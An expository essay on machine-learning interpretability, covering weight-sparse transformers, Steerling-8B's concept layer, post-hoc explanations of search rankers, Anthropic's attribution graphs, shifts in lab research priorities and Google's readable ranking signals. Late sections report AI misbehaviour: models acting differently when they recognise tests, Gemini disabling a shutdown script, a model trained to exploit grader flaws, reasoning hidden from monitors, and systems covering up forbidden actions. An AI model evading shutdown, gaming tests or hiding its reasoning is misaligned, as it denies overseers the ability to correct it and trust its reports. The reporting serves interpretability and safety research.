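
Circuit analysis starts from a task that a researcher has thought of. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from the weights instead. They sampled nonzero weights and asked whether there was a short description of when each one matters, across all the text the model normally handles.

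For each weight, the researchers ran the model with and without it and recorded the passages where the predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote as many as 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

The researchers accepted a rule only if it passed two checks. With the weight switched on only where the rule applies, the model had to recover at least 75% of the performance it loses without the weight. With the weight switched on only where the rule does not apply, the model could recover at most 25%. The researchers also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions, since a rule that is always true would pass the first check without describing anything.

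The strictest version repeated the test on ten further samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score reliably passed:

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
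| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse Python model comes from Gao and colleagues. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. On the strictest count, the sparse story model has over six times the other's share of interpretable weights. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, and changing it can shift the looser counts by up to about 30 points. The order of the four models stayed the same with every rule-writing model the researchers tried.

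Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule that reliably holds. Weights with a large effect do better, and about a quarter of them pass in the sparse models. An additive ranker would not be considered intelligible if 85% of its curves were unreadable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all parameters are explained, counting the zeros, but a zero needs no explanation because it does nothing.

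Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does then or how it combines with others. Most rules concern a single token or its immediate neighbours, and none covers a condition that persists across a passage, such as being inside an open quotation. The quotation circuit tracks that condition, so its most interesting behaviour comes from how its parts work together. The researchers accept that their method would miss weights whose role needs a richer description, so their counts are a lower bound.

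It is also uncertain whether the circuits are faithful to the full models. Drori trained the two story models and published them in a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require a stricter one. The best evidence for the circuits is the bracket errors, which the circuit predicted and the full model then made.

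### A language model with a concept layer

A builder can make one layer readable, through which all the output passes, instead of making every connection readable. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has such a layer just before it chooses a word. Guide Labs trained the model, chose the measures and reported the results. The company was founded on the idea that interpretability must be designed in, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the approach works.

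In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's list of numbers goes straight to a final step that gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites that list as a sum of three parts, so the score of any token is also a sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The labelled concepts, such as "Risk and Danger" or "Investing and Capital Markets", come from a library of about 33,700. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a fixed list of numbers that determines which tokens it favours. If the risk concept would add 1.5 to the score of "volatile" at an activation of 1, it adds 1.2 at an activation of 0.8. There are about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which training creates. The remainder is whatever the two sets of concepts do not capture.

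According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, each prediction in the final version draws on at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. A person can list their exact contributions, as with an additive model, without a separate method to estimate them.

The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions on average. That figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a typical prediction a user could put into words. Suppose labelled concepts add 6 to a token's score, unlabelled ones add 1 and the remainder adds 1. Concepts then account for 87.5% of the total, and a person can read most of the decision. If the labelled concepts add 1 and the unlabelled ones add 6, the figure is still 87.5%, but most of the decision comes from concepts without names.

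A concept's name can also be incomplete. The technical report gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution would still be correct, but the label would mislead readers.

Guide Labs used language models to tag its training text and name the concepts, then checked some of the names with people. In the first part of the study, nine people saw lists of words associated with 100 concepts. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent or noisy. In the second part, on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the word lists, giving the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The library's names therefore describe the tagged text reasonably well, but the study did not test whether someone who reads the concepts can predict Steerling-8B's output,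 as Popowski and colleagues did for social media feeds.

### What stays unreadable in Steerling-8B

The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% process the text and produce the layer's inputs, and they are as opaque as any other network. A user who asks why "volatile" appeared can learn that the risk concept raised the word's score, but explaining why that concept was active would require understanding the rest of the network. The technical report acknowledges this limit and does not claim that a person can understand the whole model.

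Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, an after-the-fact explanation method, to connect concepts and outputs to the words of a prompt. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model trained to fill in hidden tokens, so a special "masked" token appears throughout its training and gives the method a natural reference point for missing text. Ordinary language models have no such token. However, Bilodeau and colleagues' objection to the method still applies.

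The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. The company does not claim that these passages caused the output, because it is not feasible to work out what a model this large would have done without training on a given passage.

An experiment with the remainder suggests how much performance a more readable model would lose. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the layer that passed on only the two sets of concepts. In later tests on models with a billion parameters, removing the remainder necessarily made concepts account for 100% of each score. But performance fell enough that Guide Labs accepted a remainder in the final model, and even 100,000 nameless concepts did not make up for the loss.

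### Steerling-8B's scores

Guide Labs compared the model with six open models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. By Guide Labs' count, training the other models took 2 to 16 times as much computing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
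|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind them, and almost 16 points behind the best. The company describes this as competitive for the amount of computing used. That is fair, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text. All six are small models from 2023 to early 2025, far less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

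A better test is to train the same model with and without the layer. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes for each of two types of language model, and the accuracy curves on five tests almost overlapped. They called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small disadvantage that does not grow with the model. The later technical report repeated the comparison over a wider range of sizes and again found only a small, steady difference in how performance improved with more computing power.

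Those paired runs used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as many. Guide Labs extrapolated from the small models and predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse but reasonably close. Both figures are for a model with the layer, so directly measuring the layer's effect on performance at that size would require comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without it.

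The results show that Steerling-8B adds far less overhead than a weight-sparse transformer. Steerling-8B's design adds a few per cent to the parameters of a large model and makes its last step partly readable. Weight sparsity multiplies the computing required by a hundred or more, but it makes whole paths through a small model readable, from the input token to the prediction. Much of the difference in overhead reflects how much of the network each approach tries to make readable.

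### Using the concepts to change the output

An engineer may want to use the concepts to correct the model, which Guide Labs calls "steering". In the company's test, a program strengthens a chosen concept, and a language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appears and for how well the text reads.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
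| Steering, before extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the extra training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. The technical report attributes this to the lack of steering during the model's training. Guide Labs then added short training phases with steering. In the final model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt had in the earlier version, but the text read worse, and the combined scores were about equal.

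Steering also changes parts of the model outside the readable layer. The program adds the concept's list of numbers to the network's internal state at many earlier layers, and the change passes through the opaque part of the network before it reaches the concepts. An engineer therefore has to run Steerling-8B to find out what steering does, whereas someone redrawing a curve in an additive ranker can calculate every new score in advance.

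## Attempts to explain ranking and language models after training

Very few working rankers or language models have a readable layer like Steerling-8B's. Researchers try to explain the others after training, either by changing their inputs and observing the outputs or by examining what happens inside the network.

### Why one page outranks another

LIME was made for classifiers, which give each input a label. A ranker gives each page a score, and a score of 3.6 may be high for one query and low for another. Singh and Anand adapted LIME to search results in *EXS* (2018) by turning the scores into labels.

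Suppose the bicycle repair shop's page ranks third with a score of 3.6, and the owner asks why the page in second place, with 4.2, beats hers. EXS answers in three steps:

1. **Alter.** It makes 2,000 copies of the second page and deletes random words from each.
2. **Label.** The ranker scores every copy. Copies that still score above 3.6 count as relevant, and the rest count as irrelevant.
3. **Fit.** A linear model learns to predict the label from the words that remain. The words with the largest weights towards "relevant" are the ones that keep the second page ahead.

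EXS explains why a page is among the top results by comparing the copies with the last result on the list. It can also replace the yes/no label with a number, such as the copy's score as a fraction of the top page's score. These options can give different weights for the same page, and nothing about the ranker determines which is right. EXS shows how the ranker interpreted a query by adding up each word's weights across all the top results.

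Singh and Anand demonstrated the system on DRMM, a neural ranker, with the query "Rail Strikes" and a collection of news articles. When they asked why one article ranked above another, EXS highlighted "railway" and "union". This is plausible, but the paper gives only examples like this and does not measure how closely the linear models match DRMM. EXS also alters only the higher-ranked page. The shop's owner would learn which words keep her competitor's page ranked high, but she would have to add them to her own page to find out whether they help it.

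### Query words that reproduce a ranking

In *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, Singh and Anand (2018) tried to explain a whole list of results at once, and this time they measured how well they did. They searched for words to add to the query so that a very simple ranker would put the pages in the same order as the neural one. The simple ranker scores a page by the fraction of its words that appear in the query. If adding "war" and "soldier" to a query about the Afghan flag reproduces the neural ranker's order, the neural ranker may be treating the query as about a war.

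A program chooses the words by looking at pairs of pages. If the neural ranker's order is A, B, C, there are three pairs to get right. The numbers below are invented, and show how many more points the simple ranker gives the page that should come first:

| Added words | A above B | A above C | B above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| repair | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| workshop | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| both | +1 | +2 | +1 |

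Either word alone gets two pairs right, and together they get all three. Singh and Anand's program had up to 1,000 candidate words and 2,500 pairs. Finding the best set of words is NP-hard, so the program adds one word at a time, choosing the one that puts the most additional pairs in order.

Their measure of fidelity was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

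Ten results form 45 pairs. If the simple ranker reverses five of them, τ is (40 − 5)/45 = 0.78. Identical rankings score 1, and a random order scores 0 on average. Singh and Anand calculated τ for the top ten results and for 1,000 results.

A high τ does not establish that the words are the ones the ranker uses. To check this, Singh and Anand applied the method to rankers whose extra words they already knew. One of these, RM3, takes ten words from the top results, adds them to the query and ranks the pages again. The method's average results on RM3 depended heavily on which pairs it tried to reproduce:

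| Pairs used to choose the words | Correct words | τ for top 10 | τ for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 10 results only | 13% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| top 10 plus random pairs | 58% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The explanation that reproduced the top ten almost perfectly got most of the words wrong. For the query "atypical squamous cells", it included "clear", "different" and "damage", none of which RM3 had added. An explanation fitted to more pairs included "spindle" and "genotype", which RM3 had added. When a program can choose from 1,000 words to fit only 45 pairs, some set of words will fit by luck. Rudin's re-arrest example, in which an explanation wrongly cites race, has the same problem.

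Someone who can submit altered pages and see their scores can do better by deleting each candidate word from a page and dropping that word from the list if the score does not fall. On DESM, a neural ranker that compares the meanings of words, this raised the share of correct words from 32% to 55%. However, τ for the top ten was only 0.19, which means the simple ranker put just under 60% of the pairs in DESM's order, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor with this access could learn roughly which words raise DESM's scores but could not use the simple ranker to predict DESM's results.

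Singh and Anand had no list of correct words for DRMM, so they judged its explanations by eye. For the query "afghanistan flag", the method produced words such as "US", "official" and "november" for DRMM, and "flagpole" and "hoist" for DESM. They wrongly attributed this to DRMM's training data, the Robust04 collection, which they describe as news from 2004, when American forces were fighting in Afghanistan. The collection is named after a 2004 retrieval competition, but its articles date from 1989 to 1996, so they cannot contain news of that war. The word list may still be a sign of something odd in DRMM, but an engineer who acted on their explanation would have looked for the wrong fault in the data.

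### Looking for BM25 inside a neural ranker

These methods treat the ranker as a closed box. Other researchers have looked inside neural rankers to see whether they compute something similar to BM25 without being programmed to. BM25 favours rare words, adjusts for the length of the page and gives less credit for each repetition of a word. With a common setting and a page of average length, one occurrence of a word scores 1 point, two score 1.38 and ten score only 1.96, before weighting for rarity.

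Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used activation patching to look for the parts of a ranker that respond to repetition. This technique starts from two versions of a page, one of which contains a query word once more than the other. The researcher runs the ranker on both, then copies the values of one internal part from the run with the extra word into the run without it. If the score moves towards that of the page with the extra word, that part carries information about the word. Chen and colleagues found a group of attention heads in the early layers that detect repeated words and pass the result to later heads, which compute the page's relevance.

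In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a small ranker that processes the query and the page together, as the last step of many search pipelines does. They found attention heads that compute a "soft" count of the query's words, so a page about bikes can get credit for the word "bicycle". The count levels off with repetition and adjusts for the page's length, as in BM25. A simple component of the table that turns words into numbers encodes how rare each word is. The ranker therefore seems to have learned BM25's main features and extended them to words with related meanings.

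Patching is better evidence than a simple ranker that happens to give the same order, because patching changes the computation and measures the effect. An engineer whose ranker overrates pages stuffed with one keyword would know which heads to examine. But the evidence is strongest for pages that differ in the way the researchers varied them, and a ranker can respond to many other differences. Lu and colleagues also found these parts in a network far smaller than the four-billion-parameter language model that re-ranked documents in the pipeline described earlier.

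### Tracing one answer in a language model

Language models are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the intermediate steps between a prompt and the model's next token, which it shows in a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

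1. **Build a substitute.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons pass on, using a different set of units called features. The training penalises the network for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at any token. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The substitute is only approximate, so the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. For that one prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output.
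3. **Draw the graph.** Each active feature becomes a node. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection.
4. **Prune and group.** A program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.
5. **Intervene in the original.** The researchers suppress or replace a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

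The correction in the second step has a large effect. Ameisen and colleagues tested uncorrected substitutes for a small 18-layer model, using passages where the model predicted the next token correctly but didn't give it a very high probability. The best substitute chose the same token as the model only half the time.

The contributions shown by the arrows in the graph add up, as the curves do in an additive model. Suppose the feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so that it contributes 2. If a feature for naming a capital contributes another 1.5, the "Austin" feature receives 3.5 in total. This sum holds only for one prompt, whereas an additive ranker's curves apply to every page.

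Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

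The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Pure memorisation of the sentence about Dallas would not explain that result.

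In another of Anthropic's examples, Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph computes the approximate size of the answer, and another computes the last digit from 6 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

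When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the network to test a graph, they hold parts of it fixed up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that certain effects before that layer match the graph, so they regard changes in the model's output, such as a change to "Sacramento", as the most important check.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their own judgement and they say it is hard to quantify. A researcher practised at reading the graphs can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture in one or two hours, though checking it by intervention can take longer. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and leave about 750 without a satisfying explanation. Those hours don't include training the substitute.

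Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does with the prompt. A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but may still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

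A partial account like this can still answer a specific question, such as whether Haiku plans ahead when it writes a rhyming couplet or only looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. In one poem, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". This shows that Haiku planned ahead in this poem, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require understanding the rest of the model. Such features appeared in about half the poems examined. In the other half, the substitute may have missed them, or Haiku may have written without planning.

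An auditor who wants to know that a model has no hidden goal needs much more, because the goal could be in a part of the model that the method misses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and an examination would find it 25% of the time. If the examination finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. An examination that would find the goal 95% of the time would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues traced a goal in a model that coworkers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automatic grader, and found that features for those flaws were active in every conversation with a user. But they knew about the goal beforehand, and they warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation in another model.

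### The argument from complex systems

Researchers in this field have often aimed to break a network into readable parts and describe how they combine to produce all its behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against that aim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts. Forecasters predict the weather without following individual air molecules, and psychologists learn about people without tracing their neurons. A large model can take up a terabyte, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that its mechanisms could be described briefly enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across the whole network that accompany a behaviour such as lying.

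A large model can sometimes have a short explanation. The decision tree with 1,024 leaves looked unreadable, but anyone who thought of odd and even numbers could replace it with one sentence. But a language model has also stored millions of separate facts, and a complete description would have to include them. Someone can understand that Haiku finds the state and then its capital without listing all fifty capitals, but they can't use that general mechanism to predict which capitals the model gets wrong.

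Anthropic's own results give some support to the argument from complex systems. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts, and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. But neither they nor Hendrycks and Hiscott have ruled out a better vocabulary for describing those mechanisms. The argument is a reason to expect the search for one to be long, and it has little force against studies that try to answer only one question.

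### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team and others had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning and agents that use tools. They also cite self-repair, in which a network compensates for a part that researchers have disabled, making the experiment's result misleading.

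Much of their disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a small number of active features, much as Anthropic's substitute does. The team spent a large part of 2024 improving them, and judged success by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the state. Some error always remained, and nobody knew how much was acceptable. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would generalize better to new kinds of data, which was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

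The team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's internal states for two contrasting prompts, which gave them a list of numbers associated with being tested. When they subtracted these numbers from the model's internal state during the tests, the misconduct rate rose to about 8%. Their partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

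The DeepMind researchers investigated a case of their own without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added an instruction that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied.

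Nanda and colleagues want ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, judged by what it achieves on practical tasks. One commenter on the post objected that this standard would exclude the most important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. In the same discussion, Hendrycks wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

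A year later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved from its long-term programme to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while methods that translate internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such methods in some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

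Lindsey's other reasons concern changes in the models. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

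Both teams now put specific problems ahead of a full account, but for different reasons. DeepMind's researchers could explain the shutdown case with little effort because Gemini's written reasoning was informative. If later models write down less of their reasoning, this method will work less often, and examining a model's internals will become more valuable, even to someone who doesn't want a complete theory.

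### The case for continuing

An auditor who has to rule out a hidden fault still needs something closer to a full account, which the practical methods do not provide. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the present failures as problems to solve. Its topics include standardising circuit discovery, automating the steps that researchers now do by hand, and using the results to monitor and audit AI systems. Nanda and Lindsey both co-wrote the review, which first appeared in January 2025, about ten months before DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind's later change of direction seems more like a judgement about priorities than a conclusion that the problems cannot be solved, since Nanda and colleagues still do not rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time and investment.

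One of those problems is cost. Anthropic's method requires training a large substitute, and weight-sparse transformers need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for readable parts in the weights of a finished model without training another network. Each layer of a transformer contains large tables of weights called matrices. They approximate a matrix W as the product of two others that consist mostly of zeros:

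W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few of the layer's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs. If W connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, each unit in an ordinary factorisation has about 2,000 connections, while a sparse unit that reads 20 inputs and writes to 30 outputs has 50. The approximation cannot be accurate for every possible input, so the method uses a small sample of text to prioritise the inputs the model receives in practice.

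To find the circuit for a task, a program ranks the units by how much they help the model prefer right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then test the circuit on new examples, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers. They freeze the other units at average values to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and freeze the circuit itself at average values to test whether it is necessary. The tasks are small, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name.

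The method matched the accuracy of trained substitutes with less than 1% of their data, and its circuits passed the same tests with fewer connections. It worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters, although in the larger ones Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 matrices in the main layers at once, after some further training of the nonzero values. The method makes circuits easier to find, but having fewer connections does not establish that a person can read them. Yan and colleagues also chose the tasks in advance, so they have not yet shown that the method can uncover a behaviour nobody suspected.

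A more radical argument for continuing is that the networks were never as tangled as researchers believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons already have an understandable job and that researchers can study them directly. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activity. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

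A neuron that seems to respond to a random mixture of things often has a single function that has broadened. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Cammarata also retrained an early image classifier with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so at least in this case, designing for performance also made the network easier to understand.

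If this holds for the largest models, researchers can do without the substitute and its errors. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much of a neuron's weak activity is ignored. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, sells interpretability tools and would benefit if the hypothesis were true. A full account would also have to explain how the neurons combine, not just what each one does.

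A companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they will be active. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by the forum user testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters welcomes the work and expects at least some of it to carry over to other models, but notes that nobody can tell whether the techniques apply to the leading laboratories' models, because their architectures are not public.

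## Google's ranking system in the court record

Companies rarely publish the design of their working systems, but the US antitrust case against Google made part of its search engine's design public. Google's engineers described a ranking system they had deliberately kept readable for the people who maintain it.

The most detailed descriptions of the ranking system are in the notes of two calls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) covers the overall structure, and its *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) explains how engineers build individual signals. Fortune (2023) called Nayak Google's top search quality executive, and Kim had started the company's page quality team 17 years before the call. Google's lawyers and consultants took part in both calls, as did James Allan, a professor and expert in the case.

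By then the court had ruled against Google and was considering whether to make it share data with competitors. One heading in the January notes is for examples of innovations that the proposed remedies could reveal, and Kim said several parts were hard to develop but would be easy to copy. Google therefore had an interest in presenting its signals as simple in form but hard to develop. The notes are also unsworn summaries, with names, numbers and examples blacked out in the public versions.

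Nayak's sworn testimony and an internal Google slide from 2019 also support their account of the overall design. The testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). A government lawyer read the slide to Nayak that afternoon, according to the same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). The slide is especially useful because Google employees wrote it for colleagues before the lawsuit began.

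### Signals, logarithms and a debugger

Nayak testified that a typical query might match millions of pages, from which Google retrieves tens of thousands. Google uses quick scoring to reduce these to several hundred, then uses its best scoring functions to choose the ten or so that appear.

According to the January notes, the scores draw on more than 100 raw signals, which Google combines into top-level signals. One of these, topicality, measures how relevant a page is to the query. Kim said it combines at least three raw signals: the links that point to the page, the words on it, and how long users stayed there before returning to the results. Another measures the page's quality, which Kim equated with trustworthiness.

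Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its raw signals. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of a raw signal adds the same amount, so going from 10 links to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Google also designs each signal to affect ranking in only one direction. If more links help a page, adding even more never hurts it, as long as everything else stays the same.

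Suppose the bicycle repair shop's page is in third place and an engineer wants to know why it ranks below the second. In this invented example, the weights, the numbers and the choice of raw signals are all made up, and the final score simply adds topicality and quality:

topicality = 0.5 × log₂(links) + log₂(query words on the page) + 0.5 × log₂(seconds visitors stay)

quality = 0.5 × log₂(original articles on the site)

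| | Second page | Shop's page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 64 → 3.0 | 16 → 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Query words on the page | 8 → 3.0 | 16 → 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Seconds visitors stay | 256 → 4.0 | 64 → 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Topicality (sum of the above) | 10.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
| Quality | 16 → 2.0 | 32 → 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Final score | 12.0 | 11.5 | +0.5 |

The shop's page uses the query's words more often and belongs to a better site, but it scores lower on links and on how long visitors stay. The engineer can also work out what would change the order. Doubling the shop's links would add 0.5 to its score and produce a tie, and quadrupling them would put it half a point ahead.

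Google's engineers make this kind of comparison on real results with the tool mentioned in the first section, which is part of an internal debugger. During the January call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened the debugger, which showed how the search engine had expanded the query. For instance, it had rewritten "umass" as "University of Massachusetts" and allowed for the spelling "Allen". A table showed each of the ten results' scores on every top-level signal and its total score.

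### What "hand-crafted" means

Kim called almost every signal hand-crafted, though engineers mostly choose the shape of a curve and fit it to data rather than set all the numbers themselves. They may take a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and work out the threshold around which it should rise. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks that threshold by hand. For most signals, Google runs a regression on data such as page content, users' clicks and the judgments of paid human raters.

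An invented signal might turn the time visitors stay on a page into a score with a midpoint of 30 seconds:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (seconds − 30)))

A page where people stay for 20 seconds scores 0.12, and one where they stay for 40 seconds scores 0.88. If engineers find that the signal gives low scores to pages that answer a question quickly, they can move the midpoint to 20 seconds, which raises the first page's score to 0.5. A hand-crafted signal therefore resembles a curve in an additive model.

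About a million human ratings were more than enough to tune the curves using human judgment and a tool called RankLab, according to an internal presentation. The presentation is quoted in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a digest of the trial by the trade publication Search Engine Land.

The work is still slow. Topicality began as a standard formula for matching words, and Kim said that developing it further took significant effort and that it kept changing until about 2020. Rudin acknowledged that readable models need more expert labour, and Google had the resources to assign whole teams to a single signal.

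### Knowing what to fix

Kim's reason for the effort was that if anything breaks, Google knows what to fix. Nayak had given the same reason under oath. He said Google held a "deeply philosophical position" in its early years that engineers must understand in detail how the ranking works, because things reliably went wrong and an engineer then had to find the cause in the system. Google let machine learning set some parameters, but only in functions people could still follow.

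Google's published advice to engineers is partly consistent with this. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich recommends starting with an interpretable model because it is easier to debug, but he prefers machine learning to complex hand-written rules, which he calls unmaintainable. Google's curves avoid some of that difficulty because engineers can refit them to new data instead of rewriting them.

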